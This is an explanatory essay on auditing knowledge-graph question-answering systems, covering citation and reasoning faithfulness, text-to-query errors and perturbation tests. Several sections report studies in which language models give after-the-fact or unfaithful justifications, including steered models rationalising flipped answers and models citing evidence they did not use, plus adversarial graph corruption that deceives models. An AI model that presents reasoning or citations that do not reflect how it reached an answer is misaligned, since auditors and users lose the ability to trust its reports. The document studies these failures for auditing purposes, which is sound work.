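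More importantly, the experiment didn't show where the answers came from. The model could have read "Carl Weathers" in the two good passages and then cited the third only because it contained the same name. That would still be a problem for an auditor, who would find a citation that played no part in producing the answer. But it would make the result weaker evidence for the sceptics' main claim, that the model had the answer before it looked at any document. The study was also small and covered only one model.

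Fitting a graph path to an existing answer is harder than fitting a citation to one, because the path's relations have to connect and a reader can check whether they justify the conclusion. But software can easily search a graph for paths that end at a given name. Wallat and colleagues point out that systems that write an answer first and then look for evidence are unfaithful by design. A graph system that worked in this order would be unfaithful for the same reason.

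### Writing the path before the answer

Many graph systems, including *Reasoning on Graphs* and graph-constrained reasoning, have their paths before the model writes the final answer, so proponents could argue that the paths weren't chosen to fit the answer. However, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) warns that writing reasoning first does not mean that the reasoning caused the answer. The model's answer may already be determined when it starts to write.

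*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports evidence of this in five small models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Just before each model began to write its reasoning, the researchers recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They then calculated the difference between the average activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and the average for those it went on to answer "no". To predict the model's answer to a new question, they compared the activations for that question with this difference.

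The predictions were scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On two of the four tasks, spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, the AUC was above 0.98 for every model. On logical deduction it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

The lower figures make sense, because written reasoning helped most on logical deduction. The largest model answered 65.4% of those questions correctly without reasoning and 89.6% with it. The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest for easy or familiar questions that a model can answer at once. It should be weaker for a question that requires several obscure facts from a medical graph, because the model can recall less of what it needs.

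Cox and colleagues also changed the activations while the models were writing, to push the models towards the opposite answer. The answer often changed, and the written reasoning changed to suit it. In one case, the reasoning for the new answer included the false statement that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. A system that permits only valid paths would block the false statement about Messi, but it wouldn't prevent a model from drawing the wrong conclusion from true triples.

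When the researchers replaced the written reasoning with misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronism task. So the experiment doesn't show that models ignore whatever comes before the answer. A model that already has an answer can still follow a path it is given. The models were also small, and altering the activations of a model trained for reasoning rarely changed its answers.

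*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* notes that reasoning produced after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful. Suppose a model recalls from its weights that Paris is the capital of France and that France uses the euro, settles on "euro", and then displays those two steps. The path describes the steps correctly, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the facts came from the curated graph.

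### Contradictory answers and their justifications

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for after-the-fact justification in models' answers to ordinary questions, without planting errors or altering activations. They asked models to compare two things, then repeated the question with the two swapped. The correct answer is "yes" to exactly one of the two questions, so a model that answers "no" to both contradicts itself.

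One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered "no". When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered "no", which was wrong. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered "no" to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

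The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
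| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

Earlier versions of the paper gave higher rates, from 3.2% to 19.6%. The researchers attribute the fall to better filtering of ambiguous questions, where a model could reasonably give the same answer twice.

The low rates for the newer reasoning models are encouraging, but the test can detect only justifications that lead to contradictory answers. A model that recalls the right answer to both questions and then writes a plausible reason for each would pass, even if neither reason influenced its answer. This case most concerns a graph auditor, because the answer is correct and the explanation looks good. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore describe consistent behaviour as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

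They also acknowledge that they haven't settled what causes the contradictions. Swapping the order of a question might change which facts the model recalls, and those facts might then be the real reason for the different answers. This can't explain every case, because among the models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 18% of those pairs involved a change of argument without a biased change in the facts.

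A curated graph would help with only some of these failures. A model that must quote a film's release date from the graph can't give different dates in different answers, but it can still apply different standards to the same dates or choose a different valid path each time.

As of 2026, written reasoning is a useful but incomplete account of what a model does. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that most written reasoning remains faithful, and that it is better for rejecting outputs than for certifying them as correct. The models in the table are all from 2025 or earlier, so the individual rates are probably out of date.

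### What a supporting path is still worth

Proponents can accept all of this and still defend the displayed path. A mathematician may guess a theorem long before proving it, and the proof is still valid. Similarly, if a path is true and supports the answer, a user has good reason to accept the answer even if the model reached it another way. Even Wallat and colleagues, who want citations to reflect what the model used, agree that citations make answers easier to verify.

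This is a good reply when the audit is about a particular answer. Suppose a system warns a pharmacist that a drug is unsafe for patients with a certain condition, and displays the triple that records the contraindication. If the triple is correct and refers to the right drug and condition, the pharmacist can act on the warning without knowing how the model arrived at it. An editor checking a claim before publication, or a compliance officer confirming that every statement in a document has a source, doesn't need to know this either, because they only need to establish whether the claims are true and supported.

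The reply doesn't work for audits of the system itself. An investigator may want to know why a system recommended one drug when the graph contains an equally good path to another. The displayed path supports the recommendation but doesn't explain the preference, which might come from how often each drug appears in the model's training data. A developer who edits triples to correct errors, as Sun and colleagues propose, also needs the answers to depend on those triples.

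A hospital has a similar problem if it tests a system on common diseases and then wants to use it for rare ones. The model may have answered the test questions from parametric knowledge while displaying good paths. If so, the results are a poor guide to how it will perform when it lacks that knowledge. To find out whether the model relied on the evidence, the hospital would have to alter or remove it and see whether the answers change.

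## The case for letting the graph, not the model, decide the answer

One way to avoid that test is to stop the language model from writing the answer. The third position is to audit the whole system and limit the model to translating the question into a formal query, which someone can check. A database then runs the query, and a fixed template turns the result into text. In *GGC*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give the usual argument for this design, that people can inspect both the query and the facts it retrieves.

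The design separates the function $a = f(q, G)$ into three steps:

$$a = R(E(T(q),\, G))$$

Here $T$ is the model's translation of the question $q$, $E$ is the database running the resulting query on the graph $G$, and $R$ is the template. Only $E$ uses the graph, and $E$ is ordinary software. An auditor can test whether the answer relied on a triple by altering the triple and rerunning the stored query, without calling the model.

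This works only if the model writes its query without seeing the graph's facts. Some systems show the model the result and let it revise the query. The auditor then also needs every earlier draft of the query.

### The Paris question as a query

In simplified SPARQL, the Paris question looks like this:

```
SELECT ?currency WHERE {
  :Paris    :capitalOf  ?country .
  ?country  :currency   ?currency .
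}
```

The names that begin with a question mark are the unknowns, which the database fills in as France and the euro. The log for this answer would hold:

- the user's question, the model's version and its instructions
- the query, with the exact identifier behind `:Paris`, which distinguishes the French capital from Paris, Texas
- the date or digital fingerprint of the copy of the graph
- the result, and the two triples that matched
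- the template and the finished sentence

Anyone with this log and the same copy of the graph can reproduce the answer. A query also includes every match, whereas the agent in the Oscar example kept only three of the 97 winners.

### Checking what the user receives

*OntoKG-EQ* removes the model from the translation step as well. It uses five prewritten SPARQL templates for questions about company finances. One finds companies that outperformed both their sector and the wider market. Fixed code then collects the figures behind each finding into a bundle for the user.

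A finding can be correct in the graph even though the bundle omits a figure that decided it. To catch this, the audit tests the same condition on three sets of figures: everything in the graph, the figures the finding cites as support, and the figures the user receives. The limit of each set is an evidence boundary, and the audit may not fill in a missing figure from outside it. The result for each set is "positive" if its figures satisfy the condition, "false" if they are complete but don't satisfy it, and "unknown" if a necessary figure is missing.

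In the paper's demonstration data, the Pakistani company OGDC returned 8.11%, its sector 7.28% and the market −9.11%. The outperformance condition is positive when all three figures are present. If the bundle leaves out the sector's return, the condition is still positive in the graph but unknown in the bundle.

The developers found a real defect of this kind in their own system. One rule selects company announcements that coincide with a large price movement or unusually heavy trading. In 2 of the 21 findings in the first release, heavy trading triggered the rule, but the explanation included only the price movement. The graphs had passed all structural checks. After a repair, all 21 explanations were sufficient. No language model was involved, so taking the decision away from the model does not guarantee a complete explanation.

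The researchers also tried the audit on public data, using an official question about which healthcare providers in England had at least 92% of their waiting cases within 18 weeks in August 2026. A provider needed at least one waiting case to pass. Of 532 providers, 91 passed and 441 did not. One more provider was on the official list but had no records in the source data, and the system reported its status as unknown instead of counting it as a failure. The counts matched the publisher's own workbook, and a separately written checker gave the same result for every provider. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 90%, 27 providers changed status, and the system could name them. An auditor of a model's free-text answer has no comparable way to change one rule and see exactly which conclusions change.

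According to the paper, fixed wording is reliable only if the query is correct, the code selects the right evidence, and the template copies it properly. Even then, the source may be wrong. In a test, the combined checks caught 10 of 12 deliberate corruptions. They missed an altered number that left the outcome unchanged and a false source that someone had recorded consistently.

It is also unclear whether people audit better with these bundles. Seventeen volunteers rated their trust in findings at 2.93 out of 7 without the evidence and 5.79 with it. But everyone saw the version without evidence first, and nobody measured whether they could tell correct findings from incorrect ones. The researchers have designed a study of accuracy but have not run it.

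### A solver over the model's own statements

REFLEX, an earlier system described in *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023), also takes the final decision away from the model, but it builds its graph from the model's own answers instead of using a curated one. It counts a statement as one of the model's "beliefs" if the model answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true.

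Asked separately whether giraffes and spiders give live birth, their model said yes to both and was more confident about spiders. REFLEX deals with such contradictions as follows:

1. It turns each possible answer into a statement.
2. The model writes reasons that would imply each statement, and then reasons for those reasons.
3. The model judges whether each statement is true and whether each inference holds. The system records its confidence in both.
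4. A solver, which is conventional software for satisfying constraints, finds the cheapest way to resolve the contradictions.

Reversing a judgement $s$ costs the model's confidence in it, $c_s$. Breaking an inference $r$ costs $c_r$. The solver minimises

$$\sum_{s\ \text{reversed}} c_s + \sum_{r\ \text{broken}} c_r$$

In one of the paper's examples, the model rejects the statement that heating ice will leave a puddle, although it accepts that heating melts ice and that melting ice leaves a puddle. Suppose its confidence is 0.6 in the rejection, 0.9 in each of the two reasons, and 0.8 in the inference from them. The penalty for reversing the rejection is 0.6, which is lower than the penalty for giving up a reason or the inference. The solver therefore accepts the statement about the puddle, which is correct.

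Because the solver's result determines the answer, the final graph is a faithful explanation of how the system reached it. Kassner and colleagues claim faithfulness only for the overall system and explicitly make no claim about the language model's internal reasoning. An auditor can learn why the solver chose the puddle, but not why the model treated "heating melts ice" as true.

The method made the model's statements more consistent without making its answers more accurate. When the system accepted the reasons for a conclusion, it accepted the conclusion 96–97% of the time across three benchmarks, up from 86–88%, while accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. In one failure, the system had to pick the organ a person cannot survive losing from the liver, a lung and a kidney. It chose the lung because its graph lacked the rule that people can live with one lung. Missing rules contributed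 to about 30% of the 50 failures the researchers examined, and false beliefs to another 30% or so. The graphs averaged more than 350 nodes per question, so few auditors would read a whole one.

A curated graph is a better source of facts than the model's own answers. But if the model writes the query, its interpretation of the question still determines which facts it retrieves from the graph.

### A wrong answer with a clean log

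Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *CypherGuard*, give a good example of how this can go wrong. It uses Cypher, another query language for graphs. The question is how many countries Germany has diplomatic relations with. In simplified form, the model's query and the correct one are:

```
Model:    MATCH (:Country {name:'Germany'})-[:DIPLOMACY]-(c)
          RETURN count(c)

Correct:  MATCH (:Country {name:'Germany'})-[:DIPLOMACY]->(c)
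          RETURN count(c)
```

The queries differ only by an arrowhead, which gives the direction of the link. This graph stores nearly all diplomatic relations twice, for example once from Germany to France and once from France to Germany. Without the arrowhead, the query matches both links and counts France twice, so if Germany had three partners in the graph, the answer would be six. The mistake is easy to make because diplomatic relations are mutual, so the direction seems unnecessary.

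The query runs without an error, and every link it matches exists. The log is complete, and an auditor who reruns the query will get six again, but six is the answer to a different question from the one that was asked.

### How often translation fails

This kind of error is common. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 2,348 questions about seven graphs, along with each graph's schema, which lists its types of entities and relations. About 93.5% of the model's queries ran, but only 63.4% returned the correct answer, so about 30% ran and returned something wrong or nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 71.8% correctly.

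Larger models do better, but their results vary greatly between benchmarks. Cazzaro, Lennon and Quattoni (2026), in *Achieving Precise Text-To-Cypher Via Grounded Knowledge Graph Data Generation*, report these F1 scores out of 100:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| CypherBench | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| MindTheQuery | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| Text2GQL-Bench | 65.3 | 63.3 |
| Zograscope | 65.7 | 70.9 |

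These scores give partial credit, so they aren't the share of questions answered correctly. The researchers chose this measure because some reference queries return information that isn't needed to answer the question, and an exact comparison would penalise a reasonable answer. They also ran the models without extended reasoning, so the scores may understate what these models can do.

As models improve, the database catches fewer of their mistakes. *CYGNET* (2026), which presents a tool for checking queries, reports that one Google model wrote structurally valid Cypher 99.4% of the time. Nearly all of its remaining errors were queries that ran but returned the wrong result. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small model (3 billion parameters) that they had trained to write SPARQL about films. It answered 90.2% of questions correctly, and 78% of its errors were in meaning rather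 than grammar.

A model's accuracy depends heavily on what information it has about the graph. *Enabling Knowledge Graph Understanding at Scale with the EXplore Your Graphs ENgine* (2026) tested models on SciQA, a benchmark about scientific publications. None of the models produced a correct result when given no information about the graph or only a few retrieved triples. After training on SciQA, the small model from Yang and colleagues answered about 88% of the questions correctly, excluding those whose reference query didn't run.

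A model writing a query for an unfamiliar graph may use identifiers memorized from another graph. *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports that a model asked to query an imaginary graph used the real identifier from Wikidata. What the model learned in training can therefore still affect the answer through the query, although in this case an auditor can at least see the identifier and look it up.

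Software can repair some queries before anyone relies on them. Chen and colleagues measured how often the graph stores a relation in both directions, and their system used this information to correct the Germany query automatically. Combined with other checks and worked examples, this method raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 63.4% to 88.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 71.8% to 94.7%. On a second benchmark, the gains were only about nine and six points, respectively.

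Some repairs can introduce errors. If a query returns nothing, the system reverses its arrows and keeps the reversed version if that returns data. Suppose someone asks for the names of Alice's children, and Alice has none. The original query correctly returns nothing, but the reversed one would find her parents, and the system would return their names as the answer. An auditor would need to see both versions to understand the mistake.

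### Can a person check the query?

Defenders of this position can reply that a query is short enough for a person to read. A reader who sees `formerCurrency` in place of `currency` can reject the query before it runs, as with the plans in *Reasoning on Graphs*.

There is some evidence that most errors can be detected from the question and its query alone. Yang and colleagues trained a small classifier that uses only those two texts, and it flagged 92% of the wrong queries and 0.3% of the correct ones. But its training data was 88,506 examples, all about films and all from the same query-writing model, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well a person would do.

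A human reader should catch errors most easily when the model has misread the question. In one of their cases, someone asks which dramas Matthias Schoenaerts stars in. The first query is correct, but a second model, meant to repair queries, replaces "starred actors" with "directed by". Most readers would notice that. The second model also replaces "has tags" with "has genre", which looks harmless but is wrong in this graph, so only a reader who knows the graph would catch it. The missing arrowhead in the Germany query is even harder to catch, because nothing in the query shows how the graph stores diplomatic relations.

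Longer queries are harder to read and more likely to be wrong. Cazzaro and colleagues examined the errors of small models they had trained and found mistakes in 20% of queries about a single entity and 40% of queries that linked five.

Most users can't read SPARQL or Cypher, so a system might also show them the query in plain English. If a language model writes the English version, that translation can also be wrong. Cazzaro and colleagues had a model turn literal descriptions of 100 varied queries into fluent questions, and experts judged that only 65 kept the exact meaning. The literal descriptions, which fixed rules can produce without a model, are probably better for an audit, even if they read awkwardly. None of these studies measured how often people catch a wrong query.

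### Questions without a query

A database query can return entities, values, counts, or a yes or no. Some questions don't make clear which of these the user wants, or about what. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gives the example "Who is their current manufacturer of their uniform kits?" Nobody can write the query without knowing who "they" are. The researchers examined five cases in which the model had produced no query, and all five questions lacked context of this kind. A system can solve this by asking the user. The researchers also saw the model answer from parametric knowledge instead of writing a query, which is worse. Software can block such answers by accepting only a valid query.

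Questions of judgement are harder. "Which hospitals are good?" can't be written as a query until someone defines "good". The 92% waiting-time test can be, but *OntoKG-EQ* stresses that it isn't a ranking of hospital quality. A graph can list the drugs approved for a disease, but a query can't decide which is best for a particular patient unless someone first states how to weigh benefits against side effects. If the model silently replaces the user's question with one the database can answer, it has made the most important decision before the query runs. Even a clear question with a correct query returns nothing if the graph lacks the fact.

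An organisation that repeatedly asks the same kinds of question can avoid much of the translation problem. Specialists can write and test a query for each kind, as in *OntoKG-EQ*, and leave the model to choose one and fill in the names. Prefix-tree decoding can restrict its choice to these queries. The model may still choose the wrong one, but the auditor has to check only the choice and the names, because specialists have already tested the query. This would suit a hospital pharmacy that looks up contraindications all day, but would be of little use to a researcher whose questions are new each time.

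## Whether answers depend on the graph evidence that is shown

In a perturbation test, an auditor alters the graph, for instance by changing a triple, keeps the question fixed and checks whether the answer changes. The auditor reruns the query if database software computes the answer from a formal query, or the model if a language model writes it.

In the Paris example, the auditor could delete (France, currency, euro) and ask again. If the system now answers "I don't know", the original answer relied on that triple. If it still answers "euro", the model may have used its parametric knowledge, or the graph may hold the same fact in another form, such as (euro, official currency of, France). With both triples in the graph, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged even if the model read it from one of them, so an unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one.

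An answer that changes after part of the graph is deleted may also not have depended on the deleted facts. Language models often give different answers to the same question, and a deletion can disrupt a search in ways unrelated to the facts removed. A careful experimenter therefore also reruns the question on the original graph and, for comparison, deletes an irrelevant part of the same size.

### Necessity and sufficiency

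A necessity test removes the evidence that the system displayed and leaves the rest of the graph in place. A sufficiency test keeps the displayed evidence and removes everything else. If $E$ is the displayed evidence and $a = f(q, G)$ is the original answer, then

$$\text{necessary: } f(q,\, G \setminus E) \neq a \qquad\qquad \text{sufficient: } f(q,\, E) = a$$

The evidence a system displays can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary, or the reverse. If the graph has two routes from Paris to the euro and the system displays one of them, that path is sufficient but unnecessary, because the other route also leads to the answer. If there is only one route and the system displays just its last triple, (France, currency, euro), that triple is necessary but insufficient, because it doesn't link Paris to France.

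A language model would probably still answer "euro" from that one triple, because it learned in training that Paris is in France. The sufficiency test measures what the model does with the evidence, so a model can pass it by filling gaps in that evidence with knowledge from training.

An auditor needs both tests, because evidence that fails the necessity test may not have affected the answer, and evidence that fails the sufficiency test probably omits some of what the system used.

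### Corrupted graphs and small models

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of whether models that use a graph to answer questions depend on the graph making sense.

The experiments used ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge with triples such as (child, at location, classroom), and two multiple-choice benchmarks, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. The two models, RN and MHGRN, each combined BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, with a graph encoder. For each answer option, the model turned the text into one vector and the related triples into another, then calculated a score from the two. It chose the option with the highest score.

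The researchers trained each model with the original graph, froze its weights, and corrupted the whole graph in one of four simple ways. They swapped relations between randomly chosen triples, replaced each relation with the one a separate model rated least plausible, connected entities that had not been linked, or deleted all but ten triples.

| Graph at test time | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN |
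|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 62.0% | 53.4% | 53.4% |
| Original | 66.8% | 68.0% | 56.9% | 57.2% |
| Relations swapped | 67.0% | 67.3% | 53.4% | 53.4% |
| Relations replaced | 66.8% | 67.6% | 53.4% | 52.2% |
| Entities relinked | 66.6% | 67.0% | 53.4% | 52.2% |
| All but ten triples deleted | 66.8% | 67.6% | 52.2% | 51.0% |

On OpenBookQA, RN scored 66.8% with the original graph, with every relation replaced by an implausible one, and with almost no graph left. Its 4.8-point advantage over a model without a graph therefore can't have come mainly from using facts in the graph during the test. When the researchers replaced the graph vector with zeros, RN still scored 64.8% and MHGRN 66.4%. Some of the gain may have come from training a larger network.

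Accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change, because some may become right while others become wrong. The paper reports only overall accuracy, but an auditor checking whether answers depend on the graph evidence would want the share of answers that changed.

On CommonsenseQA, the simple corruptions removed almost all of the gain from the graph, and some pushed accuracy below the level without one. The models did depend on the graph here, perhaps because the benchmark's creators built its questions from ConceptNet.

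Raman and colleagues then trained a program to find more deceptive corruptions. It replaced relations by trial and error and was rewarded for keeping the question-answering model accurate. It could choose only from the least plausible replacements. On CommonsenseQA, the average plausibility of the triples fell from 0.94 to about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet RN kept 55.2% of the gain from the graph and MHGRN kept 55.5%. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was about the same as with the original graph. A graph that makes little sense to people can therefore still be useful to a model. But the program searched for corruptions that the models would tolerate, so its success is weak evidence of how they respond to ordinary errors.

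The researchers also asked three people to rate the paths that MHGRN had weighted most heavily on 30 questions it had answered correctly. With the original graph, the paths scored about 0.36 out of 1 for readability on both benchmarks. For usability, meaning relevance to the question and answer, they scored only 0.08 on CommonsenseQA and 0.11 on OpenBookQA. On CommonsenseQA, the paths from the deceptive graph scored about as well. The raters agreed only slightly, so the exact scores are unreliable, but most of these paths clearly weren't helpful explanations.

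These models were small, predated large language models, and received the graph as vectors. A current model that reads triples as text may behave quite differently. Even so, a gain in accuracy from adding a graph does not show that the model uses the graph's facts.

### Removing the path from the prompt

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) covers the simplest current design, in which triples appear in the prompt as text. Canedo tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, on 125 questions about Wikidata. Each question came with a reference query, and Canedo defined the answer path as the triples that this query uses. The standard prompt contained 50 triples, made up of the answer path and true facts about nearby entities.

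One experiment kept the answer path and replaced all the other triples with triples from an unrelated question. Across the four models tested, F1 (here on a scale from 0 to 1) changed by 0.003, well within the margin of error. The answer path took up 23 of the 50 triples on average, so about half the prompt stayed relevant even in the most extreme condition.

Another experiment replaced the path as well. When the models were told to use only the supplied facts, F1 fell from 0.579 to 0.005, because they generally declined to answer. When they were also allowed to use their own knowledge, F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.231, and nearly all of the remaining score came from questions they could answer without a graph.

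This swap both removes the path and adds irrelevant triples. Irrelevant triples did no measurable harm when the path was present, so the drop is much more likely to come from losing the path.

Canedo also tested, in effect, whether the answer path alone is sufficient. On the 77 questions common to all conditions, F1 was 0.752 with the path alone, 0.737 with 25 triples and 0.730 with 50. None of these differences is statistically significant. In an earlier version of the comparison, the path alone scored much lower than 25 triples (0.591 against 0.737) because its score covered all 125 questions, while the other covered only the 77, which were easier on average. Comparisons of scores across altered graphs therefore need to use the same questions.

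The study scored citations separately from answers. The models listed triples as evidence, and Canedo measured the share that matched a triple in the prompt. The paper calls this share "evidence faithfulness", although a match shows only that the model had received the triple. As irrelevant triples replaced relevant ones, the share fell slightly, from 0.914 to 0.888, while answer accuracy stayed flat. Requiring the models to list evidence before answering raised the share by 0.028 and lowered F1 by 0.021. Citation quality and answer quality are therefore poor guides to each other.

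Canedo's experiments show that answers depended on the supplied facts. They do not show that answers depended on the triples each model cited, which are the facts a user would have seen, because Canedo removed the reference path instead of those triples.

### Removing what an agent cited

An agent that explores a graph chooses what to read and may cite only a little of it. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, May 2026) tested whether such an agent's citations were necessary for its answers and whether they were sufficient.

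The researchers chose 30 multi-hop questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a benchmark based on Wikipedia, and built a graph of 1,815 entities and 1,692 relationships. The graph was only partly curated, because it combined the benchmark's annotated triples with automatically extracted material. The agent could also open text passages attached to the entities. All the systems used Mistral-Small-4. To limit the influence of knowledge from the model's training, the researchers dropped the five questions it answered correctly without evidence, which left 25.

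They tested three versions of the agent. The free version could cite anything. The visited-only version had its citations rejected if they named entities it had not visited. The evidence-first version had to submit its evidence for validation before it could answer. On average, the agents visited 10 to 12 entities per question and cited about two.

For every question, the researchers sorted the graph's entities into those the agent cited, those it visited but didn't cite, and those it didn't visit. They then altered the graph based on these groups and ran a fresh agent on the same question.

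| Graph available to the new agent | Free | Evidence-first | Visited-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 80% | 72% |
| Cited entities removed | 36% | 32% | 40% |
| Random removal of the same size | 84% | 76% | 80% |
| Only cited entities kept | 68% | 28% | 24% |
| All entities kept, but only the cited ones' text readable | 72% | 60% | 64% |
| Visited but uncited entities removed | 68% | 68% | 60% |
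| Text and details of visited but uncited entities hidden | 72% | 60% | 52% |

With 25 questions, each question accounts for four percentage points. The agents gave 8 to 12 fewer correct answers when the cited entities were removed. With random removal, one version gave one fewer correct answer and the other two gave two more each. This is fairly strong evidence that the citations usually pointed to something the agent needed, but not that they always did, because roughly a third of the originally correct answers stayed correct without the cited entities.

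Removing the cited entities changed between 68% and 76% of the agents' answers in some way. Random removal changed between 31% and 36% of them, so a good part of the change probably had nothing to do with the citations. However, the paper describes the random set inconsistently, once as passages of text and once as entities. Removing passages would leave the graph's links intact, which would be a milder test than removing entities.

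In the sufficiency test, where only the entities an agent had cited were available, the free agent lost just two correct answers, while the evidence-first agent's accuracy fell from 80% to 28% and the visited-only agent's from 72% to 24%. This is the opposite of what one would expect, since the constraints were meant to make citations more trustworthy. The paper does not explain the difference. The checks may be hard to satisfy in a graph with two entities left, in which case the drop reflects the procedure as much as the evidence.

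A more general problem with rerunning an agent in a changed graph is that the new agent has to find its way to the answer again. Suppose a question asks where the director of a film was born. The original agent starts at the film, follows a link to the director, reads the birthplace and cites only the director. The reduced graph still contains the director's birthplace but not the film, so the new agent may never discover whom the question is about. It would then fail even though the cited entity supplied the original answer.

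One condition partly addresses this. When the researchers kept every entity but let the agent read only the text of the cited ones, the two constrained agents recovered to 60% and 64%. Much of their loss therefore came from missing links and entity details, not missing text. Terrenzi and colleagues conclude that the surrounding graph helps produce the answer and that citations should account for it. That is plausible, but the agents could still read the details of uncited entities and could have used them either to navigate or as evidence. Giving the model the cited material directly, with no search, would help separate these explanations.

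The evidence about entities that the agents visited but didn't cite is weaker. Removing these entities led to two or three fewer correct answers, which is barely more than the variation under random removal. Oddly, hiding their text and details hurt the two constrained agents' performance more than removing them altogether. The researchers attribute this difference to the loss of the entities' details, but removing the entities also removes their details. The agents may have wasted steps on entities that turned out to be empty.

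The researchers acknowledge that the study is small, covers one model, and uses a graph made for the purpose. Its results still give auditors good reason to ask for the full log of an agent's search, because a list of two entities leaves out most of what the agent visited.

### Evidence retrieved and evidence cited

The ranking of systems can also reverse when they are compared on what they cite instead of what they retrieve. *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability* (Akarsu, Büyükçolak and colleagues, 2026) reports such a reversal in a study of aviation software requirements. Engineers who follow the DO-178C standard link each requirement to the one it derives from and to the tests that verify it, and certification authorities increasingly want to audit these chains.

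The graph-based system in the study finds eight requirements whose text is similar to the question and follows their links for up to two hops. It then gives up to 15 items to GPT-5.4, which writes an answer that cites them by identifier. The researchers knew which items were relevant to each question, so they could score the retrieved items and the cited items separately. They also ran the system on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia.

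| | Aviation requirements | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Items retrieved per question | 14.9 | 11.2 |
| Share of retrieved items that were relevant | 12% | 23% |
| Items cited per answer | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| Share of cited items that were relevant | 48% | 65% |

The graph-based system had the lowest retrieval precision in every setting, but the model filtered out most of the irrelevant material before citing anything, and the citations in its answers were generally among the best. In one setting, systems that searched repeatedly had better citations on the longest chains of aviation requirements.

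A companion paper, *Universal Pathologies, Conditional Consequences* (Akarsu and Özdemir, 2026), reports the same 11 to 15 items per question and the same precision of 12% to 23%, but describes the items as citations. It concludes that "over-citation" is universal in this type of system. The larger study, which Akarsu and Özdemir also worked on, instead counts the identifiers that appear in the answer text. An auditor who reads a claim about a system's "cited evidence" should check which of these two lists it refers to.

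The two papers also give different sources for their 1,132 aviation requirements. The companion paper describes them as anonymised from proprietary documents, while the larger study reports that GPT-5.4 generated them from a handwritten outline. If the larger study is correct, GPT-5.4 wrote the requirements, answered the questions and helped to judge the answers, so the scores may not apply to real certification work.

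The researchers in this study did not remove the cited requirements to see whether the answers changed, so the study does not test whether the answers depend on them. The closest they came to a perturbation test was a control in which they added irrelevant links to the MuSiQue graph. Retrieval precision fell from 23% to 14%, and citation F1 fell by 0.02 on two-hop questions, 0.05 on three-hop questions and 0.09 on four-hop questions.

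The researchers also asked language models to judge whether the retrieved text supported each answer, which they call faithfulness. When GPT-5.4 judged the same 300 cases twice on one day, 88% of its verdicts matched. Eleven weeks later, with identical inputs, only 56% matched its earlier ones. GPT-4.1's verdicts matched its earlier ones about half the time, no better than chance. A team that used such verdicts to avoid running perturbation tests would learn whether a model judged the text to support an answer, but not whether the answer relied on that text, and the verdicts might change within a few months.

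### Estimating the influence of every triple

Removing cited evidence can't reveal the influence of a triple that the system never cited. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (KG-RAG) with KG-SMILE*, present a method that ignores citations and estimates how much each part of the graph influenced the answer. It works as follows:

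1. The system answers the question with the whole graph.
2. Software removes a random set of triples, and the system answers again.
3. Software converts both answers into vectors and measures how similar they are.
4. It repeats this for 20 altered graphs.
5. It fits a linear regression that predicts the similarity of an answer from the triples that its graph contained.

The regression is a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates a complicated one closely enough for people to read it. Without the weights that the method also applies, it has the form

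$$S_i \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 z_{i1} + \beta_2 z_{i2} + \dots + \beta_k z_{ik}$$

where $S_i$ is the similarity between the original answer and the answer from altered graph $i$, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if that graph still contains triple $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient $\beta_j$ estimates the influence of triple $j$. If it is large, answers tend to resemble the original when the triple is present and to differ when it is missing.

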